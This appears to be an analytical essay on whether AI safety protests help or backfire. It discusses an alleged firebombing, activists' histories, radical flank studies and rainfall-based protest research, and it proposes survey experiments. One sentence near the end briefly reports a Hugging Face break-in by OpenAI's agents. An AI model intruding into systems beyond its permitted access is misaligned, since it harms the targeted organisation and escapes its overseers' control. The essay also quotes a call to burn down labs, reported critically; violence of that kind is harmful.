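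Transformer says that people in AI safety quickly condemned the attack, while many social media users outside the field seemed thrilled by it. It argues that the movement needs more organising, because a campaign gives angry people something better to do. PauseAI had made a similar argument after the attack. Transformer also points out that climate activism grew from scientists' warnings into a global movement without a matching rise in the danger to oil executives.

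The climate example suggests that a movement can warn of disaster for decades without producing many attacks on people, though a few radical environmentalists burned down buildings in the 1990s. It doesn't show that marches prevent violence, because oil executives might have been just as safe without the marches.

Violent language may be more dangerous than marching. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after clips surfaced of a podcast in which he said, while discussing the AI race, that the "proper reaction" was to "walk to the labs across the country and burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the race down. Marchers can hush an offensive chant, as they did in March 2026, but nobody is there to object when a listener hears a remark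 like Sherman's on a podcast.

### Whether protest caused any of this

These people had very different histories before their most drastic acts:

| Person | Earlier history | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Guido Reichstadter | A climate hunger strike and 28 hours on a Washington bridge in an abortion-rights protest, both in 2022 | Blockades, a 30-day hunger strike and an arrest at Anthropic |
| Wynd Kaufmyn | Short periods in jail for activism on nuclear disarmament and foreign conflicts | The blockade of OpenAI and a jail sentence |
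| Michaël Trazzi | AI research and filmmaking | A hunger strike, then lawful marches |
| Elliot Callender | More than a month of demonstrating outside OpenAI | A hunger strike at Anthropic |
| Daniel Moreno-Gama | About 34 messages on PauseAI's Discord | The alleged firebombing |

Reichstadter and Kaufmyn had both already taken drastic action for other causes, so they didn't learn it from lawful AI protest. Without AI, they would probably have blocked something else. That does little to help the AI safety movement, because their arrests are now reported as news about AI. Reichstadter and Kirchner did meet through PauseAI, so a lawful group can help radicals find one another even if it doesn't change anyone's mind about tactics.

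Trazzi moved in the opposite direction, from a hunger strike to marches that people could safely join. But when Dazed asked him in 2025 whether more people might put their bodies or freedom on the line, he replied "That's the goal", and he thought things might become more drastic as people grew more desperate. He meant sacrifice, not violence, but critics who feared that one strike would inspire others were describing something he wanted.

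Moreno-Gama's messages are much weaker evidence. If, hypothetically, four in five people consumed by fear of AI joined an online group about it, most attackers among them would have posted somewhere, even if no group had ever made anyone more violent. To know whether PauseAI's forum made a difference, an investigator would need to know what Moreno-Gama would have done without it. He might have acted sooner, never acted, or done the same thing. FOX LA reported that it was unclear what had moved him from online discussion to violence.

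Counting attacks won't answer the question soon either. Transformer reports that within 48 hours of the firebombing, police arrested two other people for allegedly shooting at Altman's house. They reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama, and the police released them pending investigation. If such attacks would happen once a year on average without any protests, about 26% of years would still have two or more by chance. Protests could therefore double the rate, and a year or two of data wouldn't be enough to tell. The years with the most protests have also had the most alarming news about AI, which could anger people by itself.

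Protesters' behaviour so far is somewhat reassuring. Pho noticed that AI safety advocates were less open to drastic measures than their sense of urgency would suggest. More than 200 people marched in July 2026, many of them presumably afraid that AI could kill everyone, and in November police arrested four people at the blockade. If that fear often led lawful marchers to break the law, there should have been more arrests by then. But an attack takes only one person, so one could happen even if the movement as a whole is very restrained.

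In *Live disagreements with people around me* (November 2026), Grace complained that some people imagine the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god" that campaigners might awaken, with very unpredictable results. She thought involving the public was not very dangerous. Her LessWrong post had a score of 398, though readers may have liked its other arguments more.

### Whether radicals discredit moderates

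It is easier to study how a radical group affects support for moderates, because researchers can show people a radical group and then ask what they think of a moderate one. Sociologists call this change in support, whether up or down, the radical flank effect.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants read the same description of a moderate group, but what they read about a more radical group in the same movement varied. When the radical group used tactics such as property destruction or violence, participants supported the moderate group more. Radical demands without radical tactics didn't have this effect. The moderates seemed less extreme by comparison, so participants identified with them more.

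For *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the activist group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

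The rise was small, and the study had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protest. The UN's annual climate summit took place in the same month and might have made people who followed it more aware of both organisations. The study is better evidence that the blockades didn't seriously hurt Friends of the Earth than that they helped.

*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people read about either milder protests or more extreme ones, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. People supported a movement less when its protesters used extreme tactics, and in five of the experiments they also became less supportive of its central cause. They tended to see the extreme acts as immoral and to feel they had less in common with the protesters.

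Feinberg and Willer worked on both sets of experiments. The results are compatible because the 2020 experiments measured support for a movement whose own protesters had used extreme tactics, while the 2022 experiments measured support for a separate, moderate group. A blockade at Anthropic could therefore make people think worse of Stop AI, and perhaps of banning AGI, while making PauseAI seem more sensible. Critics who expect radicals to discredit moderates assume that the public will blame everyone for what a few people do.

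This is more likely with AI than with climate change. Friends of the Earth had been campaigning in Britain for half a century, and about half of those surveyed already supported it. Few people could say how PauseAI differs from Stop AI, and even an EA Forum reader once blamed PauseAI for a disruption by Stop AI. The November blockade followed a lawful rally at the same building, so many people who saw the headlines probably thought they were one protest.

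People may suspect that marchers and the person who firebombed Altman's home belong to the same movement, even though hardly anyone would confuse a march with a firebombing. In the months after the attack, there was no obvious sign of a backlash against lawful protest. Public concern about AI held steady, and the July march in San Francisco was at least as large as the one in March.

National surveys can miss lab employees, the people whose goodwill the critics most wanted to protect. An OpenAI engineer whose employer has told her to hide her badge may react very differently from someone who reads about a motorway blockade in an online survey. Nobody seems to have run these experiments with lab employees.

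## What studies of protest show and what they leave untested

In February 2025, Ruthenis was surprised that fear of a backlash hadn't led Elmore to read the research, run a poll or record how bystanders reacted to her protests. Elmore, who trusted her own model of social change, answered that the historical record was too messy and that nobody would ever establish by experiment why past movements had succeeded.

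If history is too messy to show that protest works, it is also too messy to support Elmore's claim that the fear of a backlash is baseless. Ruthenis's warning of serious harm was no better supported, since he hadn't run a poll himself. But Elmore was too pessimistic about the research, because economists had by then found something close to an experiment on protest, though not on protest about AI.

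In the dialogue that jacobjacob hosted, one speaker, apparently Miles, found it hard to tell whether advocacy helps or harms. He didn't think this was a reason not to try, but it left him without the fervour he thought activism needs. A little later he raised similar doubts about quieter work, saying that explaining the danger to a lab might also backfire because it tells the lab that AGI is possible and very powerful. So uncertainty about whether an approach helps or harms is no reason to prefer private persuasion to protest.

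The same speaker suspected that activists matter less than they seem to. He compared people to foam on enormous waves of economic change, and thought reliable birth control had probably done more for women than campaigning had. If he was right, a large protest is mostly a sign that opinion is already changing.

### Rain on the Tea Party

Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, tested whether protests cause political change or only reflect it. They studied the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that formed in early 2009 to oppose the government's response to the financial crisis. On 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing tax returns, its supporters held rallies in 542 counties, with an average attendance of 815.

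Comparing places with large and small rallies would be misleading, because conservative places probably had larger rallies and would have voted Republican anyway. But rain keeps some people at home whatever the local politics. If two counties were equally likely to have rain on the day of the rallies and only one did, a later political difference between them is probably due to the difference in rally size.

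The researchers studied 2,758 counties, 588 of which had at least a tenth of an inch of rain on the day of the protests. They compared counties with a similar historical chance of rain and adjusted for population, income, race and past votes. Rainy and dry counties had voted similarly in 2006 and 2008. On average, about 0.16% of a county's residents protested, and rain reduced this share by 0.082 percentage points, or roughly half.

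In the 2010 elections to the House of Representatives, the share of residents who voted Republican was 1.04 points higher in dry counties. Dividing one difference by the other gives the effect per protester:

*extra Republican votes per extra protester = 1.04 ÷ 0.082 ≈ 12.7*

The paper's estimate is 12.6, with a margin of error from about 4 to 21. Democratic votes hardly differed, so the rallies seem to have worked mainly by getting more Republicans to vote.

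In a survey of about 1,100 people 18 months after the rallies, strong support for the Tea Party averaged 12%, and it was also nearly 6 percentage points higher in districts where the day of the rallies had been dry. Members of Congress from those districts voted slightly more conservatively. In 2010 the difference was about one extra conservative vote out of the 24 that the American Conservative Union, a lobby group, used to score them.

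As a check, Madestam and colleagues repeated the analysis with rain on other dates between 1980 and 2008, when there were no rallies. None of those dates produced a combined effect as large as the one for the day of the rallies.

The study also bears on the argument over whether small protests grow. Places with dry weather in 2009 had about twice the turnout of rainy places at the next year's rallies, so one protest can help produce another, as Elmore believed. But the movement's history looks more like what her sceptic described. A television commentator's tirade inspired small protests in February 2009, and within two months at least 440,000 people were protesting. A year later, turnout was less than half that.

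### Where the rainfall method fails

The calculation of votes per protester assumes that rain affected the election only by changing the number of protesters. Madestam and colleagues point out that this may be false. Rain may also make people enjoy the rally less and make fewer friends there. It may keep reporters away too, and newspapers in rainy areas did publish about one fewer article on the Tea Party that week, a drop of 20–25%. If rain mattered in these ways, the rallies still had an effect, but 12.6 votes is the wrong figure for the effect of each additional protester.

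The figure also applies only to people who protest in dry weather but stay home when it rains. If they are more moderate than committed activists, they may have more undecided friends to persuade, and the average protester would bring in fewer votes than the figure indicates.

Neighbouring counties share their weather, so 588 rainy counties provide much less information than 588 independent cases would. The researchers allowed for counties in the same state having similar results, and the check with other dates also helps, but they had only one day of rallies to study.

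For the dispute about AI, the method's most serious weakness is that it measures only differences between places. If television coverage of the rallies had annoyed viewers equally in dry and rainy counties, the comparison would have missed it. The rallies could therefore have produced a positive local result and still caused a national backlash of the kind Ruthenis feared.

The method also needs many protests on the same day. The AI rallies of 14 November 2026 took place in about twenty cities, which is far too few, and a series of marches in San Francisco allows no comparison between cities.

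### Civil rights protests and the vote

Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, studied black-led protests in the United States during the 1960s and early 1970s. He counted a county as exposed if a protest with at least ten participants had taken place within 100 miles of it in the two years before a presidential election. He followed the same counties through the elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972, and compared exposed counties with similar unexposed ones.

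In counties that were at least 90% white, nearby non-violent protest raised the Democratic vote share by about 1.6 points. Protests in which protesters used violence lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points. Wasow treated Democratic votes as a rough measure of support for black Americans' interests, because the Democratic Party had become the party associated with civil rights.

Wasow used rain only to study violent protests. In April 1968, after the assassination of Martin Luther King, 137 violent protests broke out, nearly all within a week. By comparing places according to how much it rained that week, he estimated that nearby violence lowered the Democratic vote among white voters by between 5.6 and 7.9 points. Rain earlier or later in the month had no clear relationship with the vote, as one would expect if the unrest caused the drop.

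The evidence that violence did harm is stronger than the evidence that non-violence helped. The estimate for non-violent protest relies on comparisons between similar counties, and activists may have marched where opinion was already changing. Following the same county over time controls for its permanent characteristics, but not for every change that coincided with a protest.

AI protesters disagree about whether to break the law, but Wasow's category of non-violent protest includes sit-ins and other illegal acts. His study therefore can't show whether PauseAI's rule against civil disobedience is wise, though it does support keeping violence out of the movement.

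He thought protests influenced voters mainly through the press. Increases in non-violent protest tended to come before increases in front-page headlines and speeches in Congress about civil rights, while violent protest came before talk of riots. In his account, police violence against peaceful protesters attracted the most sympathetic coverage, and he quotes a reporter who found an orderly picket in Mississippi dull because nobody had been hurt. An AI march with a friendly police escort is much safer, but it lacks the police violence that helped make the civil rights protests front-page news.

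### What reviewers conclude

The non-profit Social Change Lab has reviewed more than 60 academic studies of protest, according to *How effective are protests?* by Ozden, who worked on the project. The group's *Protest Outcomes Literature Review* rates the evidence as moderate for effects on public opinion, public discussion and voting. It calls the evidence on policymaking more mixed, because the results depend heavily on political institutions and on what the public already thinks.

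Protests tend to have small effects on public opinion. Climate Advocacy Lab's *Protest movements*, a summary of the group's wider report, puts the typical change at 2–5% of the population. It adds that most protest movements have little success, but a few achieve enough to justify funding a range of them.

That reasoning holds only if the failures do little harm. Suppose that one movement in 20 does 100 units of good and the other 19 do nothing. The average is 5 units, so a funder who backs all 20 does well. If each of the 19 failures instead does 6 units of harm, the average falls to −0.7. The harms that critics of AI protest worry about could therefore matter even if each is small compared with the benefit of a successful campaign.

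A commenter on *Protest movements*, the EA Forum post that presented the wider report, doubted the quality of the studies behind it. The commenter noted that if researchers ran 1,000 studies of a tactic that had no effect, about 50 would produce statistically significant results by chance. A reviewer who saw mainly those 50 could conclude that the tactic worked. However, about half of the 50 should show harm, so if all the published results were favourable, that would suggest either a real effect or a reluctance to publish unfavourable results.

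The commenter also distrusted Social Change Lab's surveys of the British public before and after major protests, because people may give the answer they think the interviewer wants. A comparison group wouldn't solve this if the protest itself made people more likely to give that answer. The report also said it wasn't about the typical protest, but did not make clear which protests it was about.

Figures can also grow as campaigners repeat them. *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), from the Climate Emergency Fund, which finances disruptive climate activism, puts the rise in support for Friends of the Earth after the M25 protests at 3.3 points, or about two million people. The published rise was 2.6 points, or about 1.6 million people by the same conversion.

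Dickens (2025), in *Do Protests Work?*, checked Social Change Lab's conclusions two months after Elmore's exchange with Ruthenis. He thought Social Change Lab had said too little about the quality of the studies, so he considered only the strongest. He excluded laboratory experiments because people may behave differently in real life. He also excluded most of the many studies that link protests with votes, government policy or corporate behaviour, because a correlation can't show that the protest was the cause.

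Five natural experiments remained, most of them based on rainfall. All five suggested that non-violent protest wins votes or public support. But a study of the Black Lives Matter protests failed its placebo tests, which check for effects where there shouldn't be any, such as an effect of rain on a day without a protest. Dickens excluded it from his main analysis.

He put the chance that protests work in certain contexts at 90%, and thought Social Change Lab had somewhat overstated the strength of the evidence. He was unsure how far the results apply elsewhere. This is a much better basis for confidence than the one Elmore offered. It makes her general belief in protest reasonable, but is weaker support for the particular protests she was organising.

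### Thirty to four hundred people outside a company

*When Are Social Protests Effective?* (2023), a review in a psychology journal, proposes judging a protest by the type of action, the audience it affects and the outcome in question. The protests at AI labs differ from the best-studied cases in all three respects.

Protests at AI labs are much smaller than most of the protests studied. In the counties that held Tea Party rallies, an average of 0.24% of residents attended. The same share of San Francisco's roughly 830,000 residents would be about 2,000 people, but the July 2026 march drew just over 200. Faunalytics' *Protest Movements*, a summary for animal advocates, likewise criticizes Social Change Lab's evidence for coming mostly from exceptionally large movements. Wasow did count protests with as few as ten participants, but they belonged to a national movement that newspaper readers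 already knew about.

Multiplying 200 marchers by 12.6 would give about 2,500 votes, but it isn't clear who would get them. A person motivated by a Tea Party rally could vote Republican, but neither party has adopted the AI marchers' demand for a treaty, and large majorities of both parties' voters say they want AI regulated. Even a very persuasive march might therefore have no visible effect on an election result.

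Few people have settled views on extinction from AI, whereas most Americans already had opinions about taxes in 2009 and about civil rights in the 1960s. Social Change Lab notes a debate over whether protest changes attitudes or only amplifies the ones people already hold. If it mostly amplifies them, a march about extinction has few attitudes to amplify. If it changes them, it could change them more on an unfamiliar subject, but in either direction.

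Madestam and colleagues think the rallies worked largely through personal contact. The effects were local and didn't fade, and many local Tea Party groups began with organisers who had first met at a rally. This suggests that what protesters do afterwards deserves more attention than it got in the forum debate, much of which concerned what strangers think when they see a protest. If Scott Alexander was right that half of the July marchers came from outside AI safety circles, the contacts they made may matter more than the impression they left on people walking past OpenAI.

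The studies also measure votes, opinion polls and roll calls in Congress, which can't show whether a protest would lead OpenAI to train its next model more slowly or to stop answering a safety researcher's emails. Most of the research on corporate behaviour is the kind that Dickens set aside. The studies' results apply better to the marches of autumn 2026 that demanded a treaty, because those were really aimed at elected politicians, even though the crowd stood outside a lab.

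There seems to be no published experiment on how people react to a protest at an AI lab. The closest are the trials by Hoes and Gilardi and by Social Change Lab, which varied the harms people read about, not how campaigners raised them. So nobody has yet done the inquiry Ruthenis asked for.

### An experiment on protests and letters

A survey experiment could test several of the forum claims at once. Each participant would read one of three versions, chosen at random, of a short news report in which a researcher warns that advanced AI could kill people on a huge scale. In the first version, the researcher and 200 others have marched to a lab to demand a treaty. In the second, they have signed an open letter with the same demand. The third mentions neither the march nor the letter.

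Everyone would then say how serious they think the danger is, whether they support a treaty, how sincere the researcher seems, and how much they trust AI safety researchers who weren't involved. If protest makes the cause look eccentric, people who read about the march should trust those uninvolved researchers less. They should find the researcher more sincere if protest convinces people that experts mean what they say.

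Testing the claim about poisoning the well requires a second stage, in which everyone reads the same careful article on AI risk two weeks later and answers the questions again. The researchers should compare the groups' final support and not only how far the article moves them, because the march has poisoned the well only if people who read about it end up less supportive than those who read about neither event. For example, the report of the march might raise support for a treaty from 50% to 54%, and the article might then raise it to 56%. If the article raises support from 50% to 56% in the group that read about neither event, it has moved that group three times as far, but the march has done no lasting harm.

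Such an experiment needs a large sample. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, known as 80% power, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. These choices correspond to the values 0.84 and 1.96 from the normal distribution. If about half of people support the treaty, then:

*people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ (difference to detect)²*

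For a 5-point difference, this gives 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,570 people. With three groups, there are three pairs to compare, and each comparison could produce a false positive. The last column shows the sample size needed to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%.

| Difference to detect | People per group | Total for three groups | People per group, corrected for three comparisons |
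|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,570 | 4,710 | 2,090 |
| 3 points | 4,360 | 13,080 | 5,820 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 29,400 | 13,090 |

A survey large enough to detect a 5-point effect is feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people for their three experiments. But the real effect may be smaller, because Social Change Lab's range for changes in opinion starts at 2%, and reading one article probably has less effect than living through a major campaign. A survey with only 200 people per group would detect a real 5-point effect about 17% of the time, and campaigners could easily mistake the likely null result for proof that protest is harmless.

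Dickens excluded laboratory studies because their results may not hold for real protests, and even a large experiment would leave that doubt. People who read a report on a screen know that someone wants their opinion, and they haven't seen or heard the protest itself. Showing them footage of a real march would help a little.

### Asking lab staff and reading the press

A sample of the general public can't show whether protests reduce the goodwill safety researchers have from the people they work with. Testing that would require surveying a lab's staff before and after a march. An independent organisation could survey them anonymously, asking whether outside evaluators should have more access, whether safety advocates are reasonable, and whether the respondent would hire someone who had marched.

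It should put the same questions at a lab that the marchers don't visit:

*effect of the march = change at the targeted lab − change at the other lab*

If support for outside evaluators fell from 70% to 64% at the targeted lab and from 70% to 67% at the other, the march's estimated effect would be a 3-point drop. Without the second lab for comparison, the estimate would be a 6-point drop.

Asking the same people twice reduces the sample needed, because most will give the same answer both times. If 15% change their answer, a survey of about 470 people at one lab could detect a 5-point shift. Adding the second lab raises the number needed to about 940 at each. Surveying that many employees would probably require the companies' help. The employees most annoyed by the march might also refuse to answer again, which would make the damage look smaller than it was.

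Staff should answer the first survey before the organisers announce the march, and the second within a few days after it. After the march of 11 July 2026, a survey still open on 16 July would also have measured reactions to the Hugging Face break-in. Comparing the results with those from another lab would not have solved this problem, because the agents responsible were OpenAI's and its staff had more reason to be shaken than the other lab's.

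The fear that newspapers will portray protesters as vandals or cranks is easier to check. A researcher could list every protest at an AI lab since May 2023 and collect the coverage of each, along with coverage of the open letters of March 2023 and July 2026. Starting from a list of protests ensures that the count includes those nobody reported. Wasow began similarly, by drawing 500 protests at random from a database and then searching an archive for articles about them.

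Two people would independently read each article and record whether it states the protesters' demand correctly, gives a reason for it, quotes an expert, mocks the protesters or connects them with violence. The sample should include opinion columns, where mockery is more likely than in news reports. A random sample of 400 articles would estimate the share with any one of these features to within about 5 percentage points, provided the researcher removes reprints of the same agency story.

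The two readers will sometimes agree by luck, so researchers usually correct for it:

*corrected agreement = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

Suppose two readers each judge that 80% of articles state the demand correctly. They would agree 68% of the time even if they answered at random in those proportions. If they agree on 90% of articles, their agreement corrected for chance is 0.22 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.69, which is respectable for judgements of this kind.

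### Choosing cities at random

An experiment could establish whether protests change public opinion, contrary to Elmore's claim that none ever could. PauseAI has local groups in many cities. It could pair similar cities and toss a coin to decide which of each pair holds a protest on a given weekend, and pollsters could then survey both. Any consistent difference would be due to the protests, and researchers would not have to rely on the weather to vary turnout.

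Her pessimism is more justified in practice. People in the same city tend to resemble one another, so each additional interview there adds less information. Suppose there are ten protest cities and ten others, with a correlation of only 0.01 between residents of the same city. However many people the pollsters interview, each set of cities can provide no more information than about 1,000 independent people would. Detecting a 5-point effect requires 1,570 per set. Surveying the same people before and after would help, as would repeating the study over several weekends. But most residents would never hear of a protest by thirty people, and including them would dilute any effect on those who did.

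The survey experiment on marches and letters would be the most useful place to start. Elmore and Ruthenis could each write down beforehand what they expect and what result would change their minds. She might predict that a report of a march leaves trust in other safety researchers unchanged, and he might predict that trust falls by at least 5 points. A pollster could get them results within a few weeks.
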